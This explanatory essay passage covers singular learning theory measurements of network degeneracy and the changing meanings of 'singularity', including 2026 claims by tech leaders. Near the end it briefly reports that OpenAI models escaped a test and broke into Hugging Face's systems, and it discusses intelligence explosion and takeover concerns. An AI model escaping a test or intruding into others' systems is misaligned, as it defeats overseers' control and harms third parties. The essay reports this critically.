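Lau and colleagues first tested it on deep linear networks, whose units only add up their weighted inputs. The exact λ is known for these networks, and the estimates were accurate for those with up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower λ and better accuracy on new images, even though the loss on the training images fell to zero in most runs. The true λ for this network is unknown, so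 the estimates are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

### Stages of learning in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ repeatedly during training. Their first model was a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, but with only two layers and about 3 million parameters. It learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. They divided training into stages at the points where λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model did.

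| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some parts of the model began to attend to the preceding token, and λ fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other parts learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next |
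| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An induction circuit, which forms in the third and fourth stages, lets a model learn from its context. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the circuit predicts "Lovelace", even if the name was not in the training data.

The second model had about 50,000 parameters. It received a series of noisy points from a randomly chosen linear function and had to predict the next value. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict zero, which is the best guess that doesn't use the earlier points. It learned to use those points between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000, λ fell markedly. During this period the model continued to improve on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many of the weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that these zero weights partly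 explain the fall in λ, because the output stopped depending on many other parameters.

The stages are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, because similar stages appeared when training started from different random numbers. The link with behaviour is less certain. The researchers searched for changes after drawing the boundaries between stages, and a network changes in so many ways during training that they could expect to find something in most intervals. They found nothing in the last stage of each model. They describe the results as preliminary and say it has not yet been established whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in behaviour.

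Later papers study smaller parts of a network or other tasks. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the method to single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up earlier tokens. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses λ as its main tool for tracking how transformers learn to sort. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) examines how far the free energy can predict grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right.

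### Why stages might occur

The free energy may explain why some changes are abrupt. If one region of parameter space has a higher loss and a lower λ than another, it has the lower free energy when there is little data. But the loss is multiplied by n and λ only by log n, so the more accurate region eventually has the lower free energy. This change is abrupt but predictable, like the jumps in catastrophe theory. If the losses differ by 0.001 and the λs by 50, the two regions are equally probable at about 670,000 examples. With 1% more data, the odds are about 500 to 1 in favour of the more accurate region.

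Watanabe thinks such jumps make it hard to tell whether learning is going wrong. He discusses them in a section on AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what its designers intend), which opens with Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines. He also points out that a parameter in a singular model has no unique role, so inspecting the parameters is not enough to show that a network has learned what its designers wanted. Here too, a singularity is a point in parameter space, not an event in history.

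Watanabe's theorem applies to Bayesian inference, in which the amount of data grows. Hoogland and colleagues instead studied networks as the number of training steps grew, and they call the connection an analogy. The simple version of the theory predicts that λ rises as the loss falls, so it does not explain the stages in which λ fell. A fall in λ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem.

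### Doubts about the measurements

The random walk has several settings, such as its step size and the strength of the pull towards the start, and bad choices can ruin the estimate. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the usual precaution of looking for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant. With eight walks of 4,000 steps each, the estimates for one training run took about an hour on one of Google's AI chips.

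Settings for estimating λ that work for one network may fail for another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 for a whole small network, using settings that did not transfer. The estimate for one block of the network was much steadier, at 147 ± 2. For a single unit that had stopped contributing, the estimate was negative, though the true λ cannot be.

The estimates can also be worst where the geometry is most singular. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested the method on deep linear networks and found that its values were too low and more variable at more degenerate parameters. Larger steps did not help much and caused more numerical failures. A better random walk might not remove the whole error. In the two-parameter network with a million examples, a walk that sampled the square perfectly would give about 0.42 instead of 0.5, because the log log term shrinks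 slowly.

Theorists may be able to provide some checks on estimates of λ. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds on λ, so an estimate well above its bound must be wrong.

### Doubts about the theory

The LessWrong forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* agrees that the estimate measures the size of the region of good settings around a network, and that this region tends to be larger for networks that do well on new data. But it argues that the estimate mostly does not describe the geometry of a singularity, because a small change to the loss destroys singularities.

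The two-parameter network illustrates both sides of this argument. If the correct output is 0.001 × tanh(x) instead of zero, only two settings fit exactly: a = 0.001 with b = 1, and a = −0.001 with b = −1. The Fisher matrix is invertible at both, so λ is 1 and the singularity no longer affects the formula for very large n. But a million examples provide almost no evidence that the output isn't zero, since the total difference in log probability is only about 0.2. The network still behaves almost as if the correct output were zero. With a billion examples the difference is about 200, and the regular formula applies. The exact λ may therefore be the wrong number for a real network, but a nearby singularity can still affect what the network learns from limited data.

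A related post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that Watanabe's formula is exact with enough data, but argues that for networks with very many parameters the errors could be enormous at realistic amounts of data.

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, doubts the theory's significance, especially as an explanation of why networks do well on unseen data. A low λ means that many parameter settings compute nearly the same function, not that the function is correct. The zero function in the example has a low λ, but it is useful only if the answer is zero. Explaining the success of neural networks would also require showing that the functions they represent with a low λ tend to be the ones that describe the world. In a comment on the post, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam acknowledged a gap between what the theory covers and what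 most people want from it, such as results for finite amounts of data, but saw this as a reason to extend the theory.

Gradient descent also follows a single path, whereas Bayesian inference weighs every parameter setting at once, so training may never reach a region that the theory favours for its size. The best response to this objection so far is a 2023 study, cited by Hoogland and colleagues, of small autoencoders, which are networks that compress and reconstruct their input. In the study, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated λ changed suddenly at the same time. This shows that the two processes can behave alike in very small networks, but it is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters.

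## Disputes over the word and claims that the singularity has begun, 1997 to 2026

In 1998 Vinge agreed that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was that it suggests something infinite. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had proposed a replacement the year before in his book *The Spike*. Others have since tried to distinguish the word's meanings, or have stopped using it. But the word came back into fashion in 2025 and 2026, when the heads of several technology companies began to say that the singularity was near or had already started.

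### Looking for a better word

Broderick's spike is a graph of technological progress that gets steeper until it looks vertical. The name conveys speed but not unpredictability, which mattered more to Vinge. It also has the same weakness as Kurzweil's knee, because the point where a curve starts to look vertical depends on the scale of the graph.

In *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Brad Templeton (2004) asked his blog's readers to suggest alternatives. Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, thought the concept was important. He took it to mean a change so profound that people who live before it cannot understand it. His example was the invention of language. Nobody could have explained the beauty of a poem to people who had no words, but there was no particular second at which language became good enough for Shakespeare.

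Since the path through such a change is continuous, Templeton argued, the word "singularity" is wrong for people who know the mathematics and meaningless to those who don't. He wanted an image more like a blind corner, which drivers can't see around until they get there, though he admitted that this leaves out the acceleration. (His own mathematics slipped a little. He wrote that 1/x increases exponentially as x approaches zero, when it increases much faster than that.)

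Broderick pretended to think hard, then offered "the Spike". Other readers suggested "tipping point" and "the Emergence". A reader called Steve later defended "singularity". He said that people who don't know what 1/x does can learn, and that all anyone needs is a pronounceable label that is not already taken.

Brian Atkins, presumably the co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought Templeton was trying to name the wrong thing. If a machine improved itself fast enough, people could look back and identify a period of, say, 75.8 hours in 2018 when everything changed. In such a "hard takeoff", the word would come close to its mathematical meaning. The match is loose, since 75.8 hours is short but not a point, and nothing has to become infinite during it.

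The best suggestion was probably Brian Hurt's "technological phase change". He pointed out that when ice melts, the rules for ice stop applying and new ones take over, but the change need not be instantaneous, and part of the ice can stay frozen after the rest has melted. He was right about the physics. Melting a gram of ice takes as much heat as warming the resulting water from 0 to 80°C, and the temperature stays at zero while the ice melts. A graph of heat content against temperature therefore jumps at zero, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense even though every quantity is finite. Yet an ice cube can take an hour to melt, so a sharp change in the rules can go with a slow change in the world, a possibility that both Templeton and Atkins overlooked.

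### Three schools and nine meanings

Other writers kept the word and tried to list its meanings. The blogger Nikola Danaylov collected sixteen definitions and left the seventeenth for readers to supply (Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*). Several of the people he quotes, including Samuel Butler, Turing and Good, never used the word in this way. Those who did use it disagree about what counts. James Martin, who endowed a research school at Oxford, defined it as a break in human evolution caused by the speed of technology. Michael Anissimov, who worked at the Singularity Institute, applied it only to a greater-than-human intelligence that accelerates progress, and he excluded life extension, nanotechnology and flying cars. Danaylov concluded that people use the term "to show (or hide) our own ignorance".

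In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reduced the definitions to three schools. Each has a modest version and a strong one.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, which we can use to date future inventions |
| Event horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future very strange | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
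| Intelligence explosion | Better minds can build still better minds | The feedback rapidly produces minds far beyond ours |

Yudkowsky argued that the modest claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. Extending today's curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, as Kurzweil does, contradicts the event horizon school, which denies that anyone can make such forecasts. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, because the curves come from a period when people did the research, and an intelligence explosion would outpace those curves. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools are also in tension, because the claim that intelligence will rise rapidly until it meets physical limits is a prediction about what happens after superhuman machines arrive.

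According to Danaylov, Yudkowsky placed Vinge in the event horizon school and himself in the intelligence explosion school. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally to both. This seems right, since Vinge identified the essence of the singularity as superhumanity in one part of his 1993 paper and as the runaway in another.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a longer list in a 2010 survey of mathematical models, *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity*. He found nine meanings:

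- accelerating change in technology, and with it the economy and society
- technology that makes it quicker to develop better technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as a world run by machines
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection makes society unstable until it has to work differently
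- an inflexion point, at which growth along an S-curve stops accelerating and begins to slow down
- infinite progress in a finite time

Only the last of these is a finite-time singularity, and Sandberg remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible. The first and eighth meanings are nearly opposite. Two people using them could agree that the singularity has arrived, although one thinks progress is accelerating and the other thinks it has started to slow.

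In a 2010 paper, Chalmers dealt with this variety of meanings by choosing one, Good's intelligence explosion, and arguing for it. He set aside a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence become infinite, and a loose sense, in which rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences. He also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which ever faster machines design faster machines.

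His argument has three premises. There will be machines as intelligent as people before long, machines more intelligent than any person soon after that, and superintelligent machines soon after those. He used "superintelligent" to mean at least as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is above a mouse. He added to each premise the condition that no disaster, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents it.

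Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, and regarded both as cautious. By his definition, a transition could take two generations and still be a singularity.

### The institute that gave up its name

By the time Chalmers wrote, the word had become the name of a movement. Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian circle that later hosted the debate with Vinge, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the singularity. The term later came to mean someone who works to bring the singularity about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a set of Singularitarian Principles and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He wanted to hasten the singularity, but within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and he turned to working out how to make it benevolent.

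Singularity University opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California, with Kurzweil as one of its founders. It taught executives and entrepreneurs how to profit from fast-moving technologies, few of which had anything to do with superhuman minds. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, was trying to keep machine intelligence from being fatal. At the end of 2012 the institute sold its name and annual conference to the university, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

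Its director at the time, Luke Muehlhauser, also retitled his online book *Facing the Singularity* as *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. Nick Bostrom avoided the word in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that did most to bring the subject to academics and governments. He explained that people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an almost millenarian aura.

The newer terms are easier to argue about. "Superintelligence" refers to a level of ability that a machine either has or lacks, however long it took to reach. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a process, and a critic can deny that it would happen while accepting that superintelligence is possible. Neither term implies anything about infinity or about what people can foresee.

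### The rapture of the nerds

Bostrom's remark about millenarianism reflects an old joke by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, who called the singularity "the rapture for nerds" in the 1990s. Some Christians believe that in the rapture Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The science journalist John Horgan quoted MacLeod in 2008 and wrote that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He thought engineers should work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead of indulging in escapism.

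The philosopher John Gray put the comparison in historical context in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011). Most of the book is about Victorian researchers who looked for scientific evidence of life after death and Bolshevik thinkers who hoped that science would abolish death. Gray sees Kurzweil as their successor, and thinks they all turned to science for what religion had once promised.

This description of Kurzweil is hard to dispute. He gives a date after which people who have merged with machines will escape ageing, and he has tried to stay healthy enough to reach it. He replies that his predictions come from data on the exponential growth of computing, and that his critics wrongly imagine progress as a straight line. His data answer the charge that he has no evidence, but only for part of the forecast, because they track the price of a calculation and not the prospects for living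 forever.

A better reply to the comparison with the rapture is that people could believe in the singularity because they wish for it and still be right. Many who take the idea seriously do not wish for it, and Good, Vinge and the later Yudkowsky all thought it might destroy humanity. The rapture is supposed to spare believers, whereas a runaway machine would presumably be as dangerous to believers such as Kurzweil as to skeptics such as Horgan. Forecasts of the singularity can also turn out false like any other forecast, as Good's did.

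The comparison is still useful as a warning about bias, because people who badly want something tend to accept weak evidence that it is coming. When Sam Altman announced in 2026 that the singularity had come, he said, "I've been waiting for this my whole life."

### Altman's event horizon

Altman, who runs OpenAI, had worked up to this announcement in stages. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He explained that it was about either the idea that we live in a simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in a takeoff happens. On the second reading, there is such a moment, but people may notice it only afterwards.

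That June Altman published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", in which he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) explains that he expected a gradual change as AI took over more research and programming, rather than a single dramatic breakthrough. He pointed out that AI was already making AI researchers more productive. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", conceding that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. So he used "singularity" to mean Good's runaway, at a very early stage.

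An event horizon can fit with a gentle transition, because crossing the horizon of a very large black hole is gentle. What follows is not gentle, but Altman presumably did not intend that part of the analogy. It is unclear how he could know that humanity has crossed the horizon, since the position of an event horizon depends on what happens afterwards. If AI progress stalls in 2028, it will turn out that humanity had not passed the point of no return in 2025. Altman's sentence is therefore a forecast that nothing will stop the process, although he words it as an observation.

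To support this forecast, he would have to show that companies and governments could not halt AI development, or would not want to. Evidence that AI's abilities are growing would not be enough. A driver accelerating toward a cliff can still stop in time for a while, and he cannot work out from the speedometer alone when it will be too late to brake.

Altman's event horizon resembles one in physics only in that there is no turning back after crossing it. It does not mark a limit on prediction, since he went on to forecast that systems would find new insights in 2026 and that robots would do useful work in 2027. He also described the whole process as one smooth exponential curve, and such a curve has no special date.

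### The present tense in 2026

In January 2026 Elon Musk declared that the singularity had arrived, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said humanity seems to be approaching it, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. A declaration like Musk's is not tied to any one meaning on Sandberg's list unless the speaker says what has changed.

In February 2026, Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, suggested that the first three months of the year might be "the first quarter of the singularity" (TBPN Digest's *Stripe Collison brothers reveal 34% growth, tender offer* (2026)). At the company's conference that spring, Patrick Collison opened by declaring it day 119 of the singularity, counting from 1 January.

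He then asked Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, two investors who work at Meta, for their thoughts. Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* has the transcript. Friedman agreed that "we are in the singularity", but called this the slow part, because people at the AI companies still have to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep, which slows the improvement of the models. He said every company's main project was to take people out of the process, and progress would then speed up sharply. He thought even the most pessimistic people in the field expected this within 15 or 20 years.

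Friedman therefore had an intelligence explosion in mind and placed its decisive step in the future. Gross was much less sure what the word meant, saying, "We don't really know what a singularity is." He compared it to China's entry into the world economy, which made goods far cheaper, but said he could not tell whether AI would push prices up or down. He also proposed dating the singularity to early 2026 for another reason, because worries about safety had begun to limit how fast large companies adopted AI, even though this would slow a takeoff.

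By August, Stripe had told its investors in a letter that the singularity was "a fuzzy and perhaps already overworked term", but that the company had settled on 1 January as its start date and had been operating on that basis since (TechSpot (2026)). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Stripe used the word to mean a major inflection point in long-term trends. Stripe's revenue had grown by 41% in a year, and the company argued that it was better off staying private at such a moment.

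This is a mild form of the accelerating change meaning. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve starts bending the other way, and a function can be smooth there. Stripe's definition therefore does not describe a singularity in any of the technical senses. The date is also a convention, as Stripe acknowledges with the words "we decided".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended Google's developer conference in May by saying that we are "at the foothills of the singularity". The phrase implies that the peak is still to come, but in an interview a few hours later he said that the singularity, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in" (Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*). He thought something had begun because AI agents were becoming useful, programming with AI was starting to work properly, and parts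 of science and mathematics were speeding up.

According to La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis, el Premio Nobel de Google*, Hassabis does not expect superintelligence to arrive on a particular day. He thinks nobody can predict with certainty what will follow the full version of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas, which he places a few years away. His view therefore combines acceleration now with a prediction horizon later. He has also proposed a demanding test for that later stage, in which a model trained only on what people knew in 1901 would have to discover what Einstein published in 1905.

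### One sentence and four definitions

OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A few days later, on 25 July, the podcast Relentless released an interview in which Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He expected the results to be hugely positive. He recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had discussed the idea over lunch without taking it very seriously.

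Journalists reporting Altman's claim defined the singularity differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. Khaleej Times defines it as the point at which progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control reliably. IBTimes UK's definition includes both conditions and adds that AI must surpass human intelligence. According to the headline of Gameblog's *« J'ai attendu ça toute ma vie »* (2026), Altman says AI has already surpassed human intelligence.

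The reports don't quote him giving any of these definitions. The last is the least likely to be what he meant, since in 2025 he had predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence in every respect by 2030. Khaleej Times cautions that his remark does not confirm that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence or a system that can improve itself without end. Traders on the betting site Polymarket gave only an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce general intelligence by the end of the year. If the singularity requires a machine that can do everything people can, most of these traders did not seem to think it had happened.

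### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case that the singularity has already begun. On 17 October, he told finance officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, "The singularity is here." *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines it as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up.

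Clark observed that countries have had to employ more and more researchers to keep making discoveries. He argued that AI could reverse this trend because a machine that does research can be copied, and he contrasted it with himself, a single person who had taken almost forty years to produce. His evidence from 2026 included proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI could operate remotely. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

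These examples mostly concern what AI can contribute to research, which differs from how fast research is advancing. Ten times as much code need not mean ten times as much progress. Clark was careful about this distinction in places, calling the scientific results "the first signs" and saying he expected science as a whole to accelerate in the coming years.

He also quoted Vinge's description of a point at which our models must be discarded, but then presented a scenario modelled by Anthropic's economists. In this extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario, American output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, from just under $31 trillion now (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026)). That is an increase of 43% in four years, or about 9.4% a year. At 2% a year, the same growth would take 18 years. A rate of 9.4% would be exceptionally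 fast for a rich country, but it is less than half of the 20% a year that Nordhaus chose to mark a singularity and less than a third of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

The lecture's title, "Inside the Event Horizon", has a similar problem. Clark said policymakers had a shrinking window to act, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). But nobody inside a real event horizon can change where they end up, so if policymakers can still affect the outcome, humanity is better described as still outside.

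Although Clark held in October 2026 that the singularity had begun, he did not think that machines could already produce their own successors. In May he had put the chance of a system that trains a more powerful one without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028 (The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026)). Four days before the lecture, Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reported that he now considered 2027 the most likely date. One reason was a test called TasteVal, in which models proposed experiments on eight problems in AI development. But the researchers who ran it supplied the problems, and no model had to train a new AI.

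### Can a singularity be gradual?

Good and Vinge would both have allowed a slow start. Good used "explosive" to mean only far faster than any earlier science, and Vinge hoped for a slow transition. Chalmers allowed decades for each of his later steps. A change can be both slow and fundamental, as with the melting ice cube and Templeton's historical example of language. People who lived through the development of language would hardly have noticed it, but their descendants lived in a way that nobody could have described to their ancestors.

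Hyperbolic growth also looks ordinary at first. In the first section's example, where x becomes infinite in year 10, x is growing by only about 14% a year in year 3. Friedman's "slow part" is what someone should expect to see whether a runaway is under way or progress is just fairly fast.

So a slow change can still be a singularity in Good's or Vinge's sense, but Good's sense requires an ultraintelligent machine that designs better machines, and Vinge's requires superhuman intelligence of some kind. Friedman and Clark both think that people still play an essential part in improving AI, and Hassabis thinks general intelligence is a few years away. By their own accounts, neither requirement has been met yet.

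A defender could answer that a process begins before its most important step, that computers now help to design their successors, and that perhaps the rest will follow. But engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, as Kurzweil pointed out in 2001. If that feedback is enough, the singularity began long before 1 January 2026. A smooth growth equation does not give a starting date, just as an exponential curve has no point where growth suddenly takes off.

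Some of these claims would lose little without the word "singularity". If Stripe had told its investors that AI was changing business unusually fast, they would have learned as much. Most of Clark's lecture would also be unaffected, because its argument is about faster science. Friedman's remarks would lose something, because he expects the pace to change abruptly once people are out of the loop, and "fast change" does not express that. In 2026 the word seems to have usually meant acceleration, though some speakers also used it to announce a runaway that they expected but could not yet point to.

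Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI consciousness as speculation about concepts that people had made up, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). But people can still check whether a made-up concept applies. People made up the concept of a recession, and economists can check whether one has happened because they agreed on what counts as one. People who use the word "singularity" have never agreed on what would count as one.

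Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, had earlier compared Altman's escalating promises to those of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos turned out to be a fraud (IBTimes UK). His argument is about whether to trust Altman and would not apply to a better-supported claim, but it does draw attention to the speakers' interests. Altman, Hassabis and Clark all work for companies that sell AI, and Stripe says that 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of the top 50 in AI build on its platform (Axios). Clark acknowledged his own interest, describing himself as both a narrator of AI developments and one of the people behind them.

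Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said he was deeply concerned about the direction of AI development and called the break-in at Hugging Face a wake-up call (Gameblog). His worry does not depend on whether the singularity has begun, because a machine can escape from a test without being more intelligent than the people who set it.

Clark's forecast about successors is among the easiest of the 2026 claims to check, because it concerns whether a system will train a more powerful one without human help by the end of 2028. If none does, that will count against the forecast, but his claim that the singularity is here could still hold, because his definition requires only that science speed up enough for people to struggle to keep up with it.
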